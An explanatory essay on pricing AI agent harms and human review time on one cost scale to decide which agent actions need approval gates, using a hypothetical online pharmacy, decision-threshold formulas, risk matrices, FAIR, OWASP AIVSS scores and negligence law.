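# Putting AI agent harms and human review time on a single cost scale

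## The decision that needs a common cost scale

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing files or moving money. Its deployer, the organisation that puts it to work, must decide which actions the agent may carry out alone and which must wait for a person. Deployers usually do this with approval gates, where an action waits until a human approves or refuses it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places gates before irreversible actions such as sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. It also gives a typical escalation rule, under which the agent calls a human if its estimated chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the action would cost more than the agent's spending limit.

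At each gate, the deployer pays someone to read the request while the user waits. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that reviewers can do the job worse when they face too many requests or have too little time for each. In economic terms, an action should wait for a human when the expected loss that a review prevents exceeds the cost of the review. This rule is hard to apply because leaked records, a damaged reputation, an injured outsider and three minutes of a reviewer's time are not measured in the same unit. To use the rule, a deployer needs a price list, a table that puts harms and review costs on one scale.

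### An online pharmacy

A hypothetical online pharmacy has 200,000 customers and an AI agent that takes 10,000 actions a day: refunds, order changes, exports of customer records, database writes and public replies. All the figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each review takes three minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, or $3, and the user's wait adds $1, for a total of $4. Reviewing every action would cost $40,000 a day and take 500 hours of staff time.

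### Deriving the rule

Take one proposed action, say an export of customer records. The decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the action does harm if nobody checks it;
- L, the harm price, which is the sum of money that stands for one occurrence of the harm;
- c, the review cost, which covers everything one review costs, including the user's wait;
- e, the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops.

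If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by its price, p × L. If a human reviews the action, the pharmacy pays c for certain and still bears the harm that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − e) × L. Review is the cheaper option when

c + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L.

Subtracting the missed harm from both sides leaves

p × e × L > c.

The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the review threshold, c / (e × L). An action should go to a human when its probability of harm is above this threshold.

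At a harm price of $2,000, the threshold with a perfect reviewer (e = 1) is 4 / 2,000, or 0.2%, so the pharmacy should check any action with more than a 1 in 500 chance of harm. If the reviewer catches only half of the harmful actions, the threshold doubles to 0.4%. A worse reviewer should see fewer actions because each $4 review prevents half as much harm on average. Improving the reviewing may be better than checking fewer actions, and in either case the pharmacy should measure the reviewer's catch rate instead of guessing it.

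*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses a similar formula for software that reads fields from financial documents. A reviewed field keeps a residual error probability r, so review is worthwhile when c + r × L is less than the expected loss from accepting the field unchecked. The two formulas are equivalent when r = p × (1 − e). An r that doesn't depend on the starting risk suits a reviewer who retypes a field and can introduce new mistakes. The catch rate e suits an approval gate better, because a reviewer who can only approve or refuse an action cannot make a harmless one harmful.

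An agent can make a mistake that harms nobody, so the probability p can refer to either the mistake or the harm, and the cost has to match. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. Suppose 1% of the pharmacy's exports go to a wrong address and a stranger opens one in five of those. The pharmacy can set p at 0.2% and the cost of an opened file at $2,000, or set p at 1% and the cost of a misdirected file at $400. Both give an expected loss of $4 per export. Combining 0.2% with $400 counts the one-in-five chance twice and gives only $0.80.

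Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and refuse actions that would have done no harm. Let f be the share of harmless actions that they refuse and g the cost of one such refusal. Reviewing then carries a further expected cost of (1 − p) × f × g, and the threshold becomes

(c + f × g) / (e × L + f × g).

If the pharmacy's reviewers refuse 2% of harmless actions and each wrong refusal costs $50 in lost sales and complaints, f × g is $1. If they catch half of harmful actions, this raises the threshold from 0.4% to about 0.5%. The increase is small here, but it would be large if reviewers refused many more harmless actions or if each wrong refusal cost much more.

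To see what the rule saves, suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily actions are harmful. The pharmacy can tell from the type of action that 500 of the 10,000, mostly exports and database writes, each have a 1.5% chance of harm, while the other 9,500 each have about a 0.03% chance. The reviewer catches half of the harmful actions they review, and wrong refusals are left out for simplicity.

| Policy | Cost of reviews per day | Expected harm per day | Total |
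|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Review everything | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Review the 500 actions above the threshold | $2,000 | $12,500 | $14,500 |

Reviewing everything is the worst of these policies, and the saving comes entirely from distinguishing risky actions from safe ones. If all actions looked alike, the rule would send either all of them to a human or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives the same all-or-nothing result and shows how it changes when unreviewed errors spread through later unreviewed actions. In its model, if an agent's expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, a human should still check roughly a fifth of its actions, whereas the simple rule would check none. The pharmacy should therefore include in L the downstream damage from a bad database write.

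The value of c can also vary. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue, where each extra minute spent on one item delays everything behind it. Congestion therefore raises the threshold, and more items pass unchecked.

### Where the rule comes from

Weather forecasters call this rule the cost-loss model, and the paper *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. If guarding against ice on the road costs C and prevents a loss of L when ice forms, it is worth doing when the probability of ice exceeds C / L.

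Chow brought the idea to machine classification in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). His classifier has a "reject option" that lets it decline to label an item at a fixed cost. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the result, the best policy is to abstain whenever the expected risk of answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. An approval gate does the same thing and hands the rejected item to a human.

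Pauker and Kassirer first worked out when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) dates their model to 1975 and gives one version of its threshold as the harm of the treatment divided by the product of its efficacy and the morbidity of the disease. The pharmacy's threshold has the same form, with review cost in place of treatment harm, catch rate in place of efficacy, and harm price in place of morbidity.

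Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added a diagnostic test and a second threshold. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests only if it is in between. With the cost of the test itself set to zero, Medical Algorithms' formula for the lower threshold, in *Testing and test treatment thresholds*, has the same form as the formula above for wrong refusals.

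The second threshold also applies to agents, and deployers easily overlook it. If an action is risky enough, the pharmacy should refuse it outright and save the reviewer's time. On the figures above, with a reviewer who misses half of the harmful actions, refusal becomes cheaper than review once p passes about 4.3%. With a perfect reviewer, that threshold would rise to about 92%. A gate with an unreliable reviewer is therefore worth having only over a fairly narrow range of risk.

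*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to software that offers help. Its LookOut system read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. Two probability thresholds separated these options, and they changed with circumstances because an unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in another task. Horvitz also noted that a designer may set the thresholds directly without assigning values to the outcomes, but the thresholds still imply such values. Similarly, a deployer's approval policy implies prices for agent harms and review time even if the deployer never lists them.

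Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for machine learning, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, even when that means acting as if the less probable case were true. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. The pharmacy holds back an export that is 99% likely to be fine for the same reason.

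### One harm needs only a ratio

With a single harm, the pharmacy does not need dollars. The threshold c / (e × L) depends on c and L only through the cost ratio (the harm price divided by the review cost), which is 500 here. If the review cost and the harm price both doubled, every decision would stay the same. Elkan states more generally that multiplying all costs by the same positive number changes the unit of account but not any decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) therefore sets the loss at 1 and states the review cost as a fraction of it. An AI answer with a 0.30 probability of a fault then goes to review if a review costs 0.20 of the loss, and goes out unreviewed if it costs 0.40.

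The rule still needs a ratio. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models a series of decisions, with a stated accuracy for each prediction, and let the models choose between acting and escalating to a human. The baseline prompts did not mention costs. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. Under the rule, those figures correspond to treating an error as about 2.3 and 12.5 times as costly as a question to a human. None of the eight is a frontier model today, and newer ones may differ. Stating the ratio in the prompt did not reliably lead models to the lower-cost choice. When the prompt said an error was four times as costly as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 63.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% without the statement. It reached 78.8% only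 when it also used extended reasoning. Fine-tuning on worked calculations did far better, but with ratios of 50 at most, a tenth of the pharmacy's.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the model and condition pairs they examined. Even a small bias is serious at the pharmacy's thresholds. With a limit of 0.4%, an agent that understates every risk by half a percentage point would let through any action with a true risk below 0.9%. It seems safer to estimate p from records of past actions and have the software around the agent apply the threshold.

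### Several harms need one unit

Most actions can go wrong in more than one way. Suppose the agent proposes a database write that merges two customer accounts. The merge has a 0.2% chance of disrupting orders, priced at $1,500; a 0.1% chance of showing one customer's records to the other, priced at $3,000; and a 0.002% chance of someone receiving the wrong medicine and being hurt, priced at $200,000. The expected losses are $3, $3 and $4. A reviewer who catches half of each would prevent $1.50, $1.50 and $2 in expected losses. None of these amounts alone justifies a $4 review, but together they come to $5, which is more than the review costs.

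The general rule is therefore to add up p × e × L over all the harms an action might cause, using each harm's own values, and compare the total with c. The sum is valid even if the harms tend to occur together, as long as the cost of one does not depend on whether another has occurred.

This addition requires a common unit. A deployer who keeps a separate limit for each kind of harm will approve the merge without review, since it stays within every limit. The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a similar weakness. Meeting any one of its conditions sends an action to a human, so a trivial irreversible action is always escalated, while an action that nearly meets every condition never is. Such rules are easy to run and may work well enough where one harm dominates.

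### Choosing the unit

The scale can use any unit that every entry can be converted into. At the reviewer's rate of a dollar a minute, the pharmacy could restate its $4 review as four minutes and its $2,000 harm as 2,000 minutes, and the threshold would still be 0.2%. Horvitz used utilities between zero and one instead of money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as possible costs.

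The exchange rate is a well-developed alternative from medicine. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* describes asking doctors for the largest number of patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. The pharmacy could ask how many exports its staff should check, at most, to stop one leak. With a perfect reviewer, an answer of 500 gives the 0.2% threshold directly. Answering that question for every kind of harm puts them all on a common scale, with one review as the unit.

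Whatever the unit, someone still has to judge how bad one harm is relative to another. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how much that judgement can affect a decision, using the example of a drug that prevents blood clots but causes bleeding. If a major bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot exceeds 5.9%. If a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed, the threshold falls to 0.3%, although the medical facts are the same.

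Money is the usual choice for practical reasons. Wages, refunds and repair bills are already measured in money, so only the other items on the list need converting, and a finance department can compare the result with a budget. Outsiders can also dispute the price given to a particular item, which is hard to do with a score of 0.7. Putting a price on a harm means that the deployer will spend up to that amount to prevent it, not that money could make up for it.

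Costs in a common unit must also be measured from a common baseline. Elkan gives the example of a cost table published with a well-known set of German loan data. The table charges a bank 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and zero for either correct decision. The 5 is money the bank lost, but the 1 is profit it never made. Elkan compares two groups of four applicants. The first has one applicant for each combination of decision and outcome, and the second has four borrowers who repay. The bank's assets differ by 8 between the groups, but the table gives a difference of 6. This mistake makes the totals wrong, though it happens not to change the loan decision. In the pharmacy, if the $50 for a wrongly refused order includes the lost profit, also crediting that profit to the option of letting the agent act alone would count it twice.

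### Valuing losses at their average

The rule compares expected losses, so it treats a 0.2% chance of losing $2,000 the same as a one-in-five-million chance of losing $20 million, because both have an expected loss of $4. This is reasonable for small losses. With 10,000 actions a day, the pharmacy faces the same kind of gamble so often that good and bad luck largely cancel, and a policy that minimises the average cost per action also comes close to minimising the total cost for the year.

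The argument fails for a loss that the deployer could not survive, because a bankrupt pharmacy has no later actions to average over. If every action carried that one-in-five-million chance, the $20 million loss would occur about once every 500 days. Srivastava and Sah cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose algorithm lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. A deployer facing potential losses that large can set L above the dollar amount to reflect the effect on the business, or keep the action behind a gate regardless of the average.

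## Choosing between a risk matrix and a model in money

An approval gate for agent actions usually needs a model that estimates how often each harm occurs and what it costs in money. Many organisations already use a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by ranked classes of likelihood and severity. A matrix is quick to fill in and needs no prices, and it can help show which actions are worth modelling.

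### Filling in a matrix

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes how a team builds a risk matrix, starting with classes of severity and likelihood. In the scheme the paper adapts from the British National Health Service, "low" severity means a minor injury or illness that adds one to three days to a hospital stay, and "very high" severity includes death. The likelihood classes are numerical, and each covers frequencies about ten times higher than the class below. The team then colours the cells, from green for low risk to red for very high risk, before it places any risks in the grid. The colour determines the response, from keeping the usual controls for green risks to taking immediate action for red ones.

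At the pharmacy, staff in a workshop might rate the likelihood of "agent sends customer records to the wrong person" as possible and its severity as major, see that this combination is orange on the matrix, and decide that orange actions need approval. The pharmacy would then have an approval policy without anyone having estimated a cost in money.

The team should rate the likelihood of harm per action, because a gate deals with one action at a time. The pharmacy's 9,500 ordinary daily actions each have about a 0.03% chance of harm, which comes to nearly three harmful actions a day. Such harm is almost certain over a year, so a team that rates annual likelihood will put it in the top likelihood class.

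### Building a model with FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for expressing information security risks in money. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, maintains it as two standards, one for the terms and one for the analysis. Linford and Brouch (2025), in *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program*, announced new versions of both, with limited changes from the 2021 versions described here.

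An analyst begins with a single loss scenario, which names the asset, the threat, the loss event, and the primary stakeholder who bears the loss. FAIR covers errors as well as attacks, so the pharmacy's scenario could be that the agent sends a customer's records to the wrong address and a stranger opens the file.

The next step is to estimate the loss event frequency, the number of losses expected in a given period. Analysts can estimate it directly from past losses, or multiply the threat event frequency (how often something happens that could cause a loss) by the vulnerability (the probability that such an event causes a loss). If the agent makes 250 exports a day, the earlier rates (1% misdirected, one in five of those opened) give 2.5 threat events a day and a vulnerability of 20%, or an average of one loss every two days.

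The analyst then estimates the loss magnitude, the cost of one loss event. The Open Group divides it into six forms of loss. The examples here are for the pharmacy.

| Form of loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Orders stop while staff investigate |
| Response | Staff trace the file and notify the customer |
| Replacement | The pharmacy rebuilds a damaged database |
| Fines and judgments | A regulator or court orders payment |
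| Competitive advantage | A rival obtains confidential supplier terms |
| Reputation | Customers move to another pharmacy |

FAIR also separates primary losses, which follow directly from the event, from secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or others react to it. Secondary losses have their own probability. If every opened file costs $400 in staff time, and one in ten leads to claims and lost business averaging $16,000, the average loss per file is $400 + 0.1 × $16,000, or $2,000. This is the harm price L in the review rule.

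At one loss every two days, the expected harm is $1,000 a day. Reviewing all 250 exports would also cost $1,000 a day but would prevent only $500 of harm a day if the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. The pharmacy should therefore not review every export. This agrees with the rule, since the 0.2% chance of harm is below the 0.4% threshold.

FAIR counts only losses to the primary stakeholder. A customer's distress over a leaked prescription adds nothing to the total unless the customer reacts in a way that costs the pharmacy money. A deployer that wants to count harm to outsiders regardless of its own losses has to add it separately.

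### Ranges and simulation

For each quantity, FAIR analysts enter a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum instead of a single figure. They should be 90% confident that the true value will fall inside this range. To check that confidence, The Open Group recommends that analysts imagine choosing between two ways to win $1,000, either if the true value falls inside the range or by spinning a wheel with a 90% chance of success. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident and should widen the range.

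The analyst also chooses a distribution, such as a log-normal one if most losses are small but a few are very large. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values at random from all the distributions, calculates the losses for a simulated year, and repeats this thousands of times. The output shows the average annual loss and how often losses exceed a given amount, such as $1 million.

For an approval gate, the useful result is the average cost of a single loss event, which can be far higher than the most likely cost. Suppose 90% of leaks cost between $75 and $7,500 and the costs follow a log-normal distribution. The most likely cost is then about $106 and the median is $750, but the average is about $2,000 because a few leaks are expensive. If a reviewer catches half of harmful actions, using $106 instead of $2,000 as the loss L would raise the review threshold from 0.4% to 7.6%. The pharmacy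 would then stop reviewing the 500 actions that each have a 1.5% chance of harm.

FAIR also assumes that the risk factors are independent, which may be a poor assumption for agents because one faulty update could misdirect hundreds of exports in an afternoon. The average cost of a leak might not change much, but the simulation would understate how bad the worst years could be. A deployer worried about a loss it could not survive should model that kind of failure as a separate scenario.

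### What a matrix gets wrong

Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is range compression, where very different risks receive the same rating. For example, a cell that covers likelihoods of 1–10% and losses of $10,000–$1 million gives the same rating to a risk with an expected loss of $100 (1% of $10,000) and one with an expected loss of $100,000 (10% of $1 million).

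A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose it has a border between likelihood classes at 10% and puts losses of $11,000 and $90,000 in the same severity class. It would then rank an 11% chance of losing $11,000 above a 9% chance of losing $90,000, although the expected losses are $1,210 and $8,100. A team that works through the matrix from the top would deal with the smaller risk first.

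Cox's most serious result concerns risks whose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse harms are rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues explain his example, which uses a matrix with two classes on each axis. A risk is rated high if its likelihood and severity are both high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The likelihood of each risk equals a constant minus its severity.

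Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the class borders are at 0.5, and severity and likelihood always add up to 0.75. A risk with a severity of 0.375 then has a likelihood of 0.375, so it is rated low, and its expected loss is 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.65, so it is rated medium, but its expected loss is only 0.065. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum shrinks as they move apart. Someone who used the colours to choose the larger of a medium and a low risk would always be wrong, while a random choice would be right half the time.

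Agent actions may well follow this pattern, since a sensible deployer restricts the most dangerous tools and leaves the agent freer with the rest. How often the problem causes real errors is less clear. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for it in Canadian data on 12 infections transmissible by blood transfusion. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, and the risks in the low class differed by a factor of 1,000. However, the real data contained no reversed rankings, which appeared only after the researchers added four artificial data points based on the trend in the real ones. The study is weak evidence for or against the problem, because the researchers assigned the severity values by judgement and none of the infections fell in the high-risk classes.

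Some teams number the classes and multiply the numbers, but the product is not an expected loss. If classes run from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, a risk in likelihood class 2 and severity class 5 scores 10, and a risk in likelihood class 3 and severity class 4 scores 12, so the second risk ranks as more urgent. If the team instead makes 1 the worst class, the same risks score 4 and 6. A lower score now means a more urgent risk, so the first risk ranks higher even though neither risk has changed. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, includes such arithmetic among 24 problems with matrices and recommends fully quantitative methods.

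Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) studied how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices. According to a summary in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, they searched a database of industry papers and selected 30 that recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. The known flaws they list include range compression and centering bias, the tendency of raters to avoid the extreme classes. They also found that cells were often coloured inconsistently, so a larger risk could get a milder colour even when raters made no errors.

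### Comparing a severity class with a $4 review

Ranked classes also cause a problem for a gate, because the team can't compare "major" with the $4 that a review costs. The team may know that a leak is worse than a late parcel and still not know whether preventing either is worth three minutes of a reviewer's time.

Giving the classes numerical boundaries solves part of the problem. If a reviewer catches half of harmful actions, a $4 review pays for itself when the expected loss is above $8. In the table below, cells marked "review" contain only risks above $8, cells marked "no review" contain only risks below $8, and cells marked "unclear" contain both.

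| Chance of harm per action | Loss of $10–$100 | Loss of $100–$1,000 | Loss of $1,000–$10,000 | Loss of $10,000–$100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | Unclear | Unclear | Review | Review |
| 0.1–1% | No review | Unclear | Unclear | Review |
| 0.01–0.1% | No review | No review | Unclear | Unclear |
| 0.001–0.01% | No review | No review | No review | Unclear |

Seven of the matrix's 16 cells are unclear. The pharmacy's 500 riskier actions each have a 1.5% chance of a $2,000 loss and fall in a "review" cell. The other 9,500 each have a 0.03% chance of the same loss and fall in an unclear cell, where the expected loss could be anything from $0.10 to $10. The matrix therefore leaves 95% of the day's actions undecided, even though multiplying 0.03% by $2,000 gives an expected loss of $0.60 each, far below the $8 threshold. Narrower classes would leave fewer actions undecided, but a matrix with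 many narrow classes in dollars is already close to a money model.

Actions with several possible harms are even harder to rate on a matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard which says that one limitation of matrices is that users cannot add risks together. No particular number of low risks equals a medium one. The account merge from the previous section would get three low ratings, and nothing on the matrix would show that it needs a review.

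### Scores designed for agents

OWASP, a software security foundation, has developed AIVSS, a system for scoring security weaknesses in agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The scores run from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, so a deployer might mistake them for quantities.

The calculation starts from a weakness's base score under CVSS, an existing scale for the severity of software flaws. The assessor then rates the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors, including its autonomy, its access to tools and its memory, and adds up the ratings. The formulas are:

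uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier depends on whether attackers have already exploited the weakness, and the mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent protections to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker feeds malicious instructions to an agent that can generate code. The base score is 9.4, the factors add up to 9, and the threat multiplier is 0.97, which gives an uplift of 0.52. With a mitigation factor of 1, the final score is 9.9.

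OWASP describes the scores as ordinal, meaning they give an order but do not measure amounts. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same difference in financial loss as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat differences within a severity band as equivalent. A deployer therefore cannot use the 9.9 as the price of a harm, or multiply it by a fixed sum to get one.

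The effect of an approval gate on the score also has little to do with expected loss. If the deployer in this example required human approval for every action, the autonomy rating would drop from 1 to 0 and the final score would still round to 9.9. If the deployer also claimed the gate as a strong mitigation, the score would fall to 6.6. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions and one who catches 99% could both count as strong, even though the first lets through ten times as much harm. OWASP calls the 0.67 limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their results.

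The scores can still help a deployer decide which weaknesses to fix first. When the uplift is large compared with the base score, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or increasing human oversight. A large uplift may therefore show where a gate belongs, but the deployer needs another method to set the review threshold.

### The case for matrices

Matrices have advantages despite the mathematical criticism. Vatanpour and colleagues quote National Health Service guidance that a risk tool should be simple, work for staff from different professions, and cover clinical, financial and reputational risks. A nurse, a lawyer and an engineer can discuss a coloured grid without learning about log-normal distributions. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented his criticism, practitioners replied that matrices were good communication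 tools despite their flaws. He answered that they lead people into the wrong conversation, though he also saw no need for overly sophisticated simulations.

A stronger argument for matrices is that the inputs to a money model are often opinions too. The Open Group acknowledges that data on loss magnitude have been scarce and that many organisations do not measure their losses. It also warns about software that reports results more precisely than its inputs allow. A new deployer's figure of $2,000 for a leak may be little more than a guess, and stating it in dollars does not make it more accurate.

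Calling a leak "major" is also a guess about its cost, and it is harder to check than a dollar estimate. After ten leaks, the pharmacy can compare its $2,000 estimate with what the leaks actually cost. Cox points out that different users of a matrix may give the same risk opposite ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues know these problems well and still want to keep matrices, but to inform decisions rather than drive them.

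There is little evidence on which method leads to better decisions. Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve risk management, and according to a summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do. Most of the criticism compares a matrix with expected losses that are already known, but a real team has to estimate them, so the criticism doesn't show that managers choose better with a rough money model than with a matrix. The mathematical flaws of matrices probably matter more for approval gates than for workshops, because software applies the same threshold thousands of times a day with nobody there to notice a rating that makes no sense.

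### When each method is enough

A matrix is enough for a first pass through a long list of tools and actions, to decide which ones to examine more closely. If its cells have numerical borders, it can also settle whether an action needs review when the action's cell lies entirely on one side of the review threshold. A matrix is also enough when the deployer would insist on approval at any plausible price, for example because the law requires it.

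The deployer needs a money model for frequent actions in the unclear cells, for actions with several possible harms, and for deciding whether a better reviewer is worth the extra money. The model can be rough. The Open Group calls an estimate usefully precise when further precision would not change the decision. With a reviewer who catches half of harmful actions, the pharmacy's 500 riskier actions need review if the average loss is above about $530, and the other 9,500 need it only if the average loss is above about $26,700. If the pharmacy is confident that its average loss lies between those two figures, it can set its gates to review only the 500 riskier actions without running a simulation.

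## Deciding whose losses count

The $2,000 price for a leaked file covers only what the leak costs the pharmacy. The customer whose prescriptions a stranger has read also loses something, and so may people who have never dealt with the agent. Before pricing anything, a deployer has to choose a viewpoint, meaning the group of people whose losses the prices will include. That choice may affect whether an action needs review.

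### One export from three viewpoints

Suppose a customer asks the agent for a copy of her household's order history. The file also lists medicines for two adult relatives who have never used the agent. As before, there is a 0.2% chance that the file goes to the wrong address and a stranger opens it, and a reviewer catches half the harmful exports. Assume a leak does $1,500 of harm to each of the three people in the file, and the pharmacy's $2,000 includes an average of $500 in compensation to the customer and nothing for the relatives.

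If the pharmacy counts only its own losses, the harm price is $2,000. The pharmacy should also leave the customer's wait out of the review cost, which then falls from $4 to $3. Adding the customer's losses raises the harm price by $1,000 rather than $1,500, because the pharmacy's own losses already include the $500 it pays her. Adding the relatives' losses raises the harm price by another $3,000.

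| Whose losses count | Harm price | Review cost | Review threshold | Expected loss that one review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | $2,000 | $3 | 0.30% | $2 |
| Pharmacy and customer | $3,000 | $4 | 0.27% | $3 |
| Pharmacy, customer and relatives | $6,000 | $4 | 0.13% | $6 |

The export needs a review only if the relatives' losses count. For simplicity, the earlier examples combined the $4 review cost with the $2,000 harm price. This mixes two viewpoints, because the $4 includes the customer's wait but the $2,000 excludes her harm. The resulting 0.4% threshold is higher than any in the table, so the pharmacy would check too little.

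Economists call the relatives' $3,000 an external cost because it falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected in the price. In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil distinguishes this third-party harm from harm to someone who chose to deal with the injurer. He argues that in a market with perfect information, a riskier firm would have to charge its customers less, so their losses would reduce its income. This is a weak reason to leave out the losses of the pharmacy's customers, who cannot know the agent's error rate, and it does not apply to the relatives, who were outside the transaction.

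The narrow viewpoint is still the right one for predicting the pharmacy's budget. The price list can have separate columns for losses to the deployer, users and third parties. The pharmacy can then use the deployer column for its budget and the total of all three for the approval gate.

### Transfers and double counting

A transfer makes one person poorer and another richer by the same amount. If the agent pays a customer a $50 refund by mistake, the pharmacy loses $50, but the pharmacy and the customer together lose only the time it takes to correct the mistake. If the agent wrongly withholds a $50 refund, the pharmacy gains $50, at least until the customer complains. A pharmacy that counted only its own losses would have little reason to check refused refunds.

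Cancelling out every transfer is not satisfactory either, because the agent could then give away the pharmacy's money at almost no cost on the price list. A reasonable compromise is to price such a mistake at the full loss to whoever had a right to the money. The price list should label this as a judgement about rights.

Lost business is partly a transfer too. Suppose $500 of the pharmacy's $2,000 is profit from customers who move to a rival, and the rival earns the same profit from them. The total loss for everyone falls from $6,000 to $5,500, and a review prevents $5.50 in expected losses, which is still more than it costs.

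Fines can easily cause double counting. Suppose a regulator fines the pharmacy $3,000 for the distress that a leak causes the relatives. The fine belongs in the pharmacy's column, but the total for everyone should include the distress and not the fine, because the government gains what the pharmacy loses. Counting both would record a $3,000 harm as $6,000. Legal fees and staff time belong in the total because they use up people's work. If the pharmacy cannot estimate the distress, it can use the fine as a substitute, but it should not then add a separate figure for the distress.

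### The Hand formula

Negligence law already weighs the burden of a precaution against other people's losses. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. In the passage that *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* reprints, the barge owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if he omits a precaution for which B < P × L.

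Weil points out that a precaution rarely removes a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of injury. For an approval gate, that amount is p × e, and the formula becomes c < p × e × L, which is the review rule. For the household export, the harm to the customer and her relatives is $4,500, and a review prevents 0.1% of that, or $4.50. Under the formula, the pharmacy would be negligent to skip the $4 review even if the leak cost the pharmacy nothing. The formula is only a rough guide to what a court would decide, and Weil acknowledges the common objection that courts do not really apply it.

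Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to people who oversee AI systems. For a deployer, B includes the time and mental effort of checking the system's output. Htin's example is a hospital whose AI tool detects tumours from patterns that clinicians cannot see, so B approaches infinity and the hospital might escape liability. It seems clearer to count this difficulty in the catch rate, e, rather than in B. The clinician's time costs the same, but e is close to zero, so the hospital needs another precaution, such as a second test. The pharmacy's reviewers have an easier task because they can compare the address on an export with the one on the account.

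Htin also warns that if nobody can define a reasonable check, courts tend to infer negligence from the accident itself. Htin proposes treating a deployer as negligent if it puts a human in the loop without designing the task around human limits. A deployer that had measured its catch rate and recorded its prices before an accident would probably find its policy easier to defend.

### Objections to the formula

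Weil accepts economic efficiency as the goal but rejects the formula for many third-party harms, because it leaves victims to bear every risk that was not worth preventing. Suppose all 250 of the pharmacy's daily exports are like the household export, and staff review every one. They miss half of the harmful exports, so one gets through every four days on average. Each costs the relatives $3,000, which averages $750 a day. Under a negligence rule, the pharmacy owes them nothing because it took reasonable care, so it has no financial reason to consider whether the export feature is worth that much harm.

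The same problem affects the choice of tools, such as whether to give an agent write access to a database when read access would do. In one of Weil's examples, an activity that could cause a $341 injury requires $100 of precautions and leaves others with an expected loss of $241. One that could cause a $6,795 injury requires $1,000 of precautions and leaves others with an expected loss of $2,049. Someone who switches from the first to the second pays only about a third of the extra cost.

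Court errors weaken the incentive further. Weil describes a $900 precaution that lowers the probability of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point, for a net saving of $100. A self-interested firm will take the precaution only if it expects courts to hold it liable more than 90% of the time.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. A deployer would then have to consider third-party harm both when setting its gates and when deciding whether to use the agent. Weil does not want strict liability everywhere, because victims can also reduce risks. He would keep the Hand formula for harm to customers. Htin prefers negligence for AI, partly because strict liability for unforeseeable harms could discourage innovation and open-source development.

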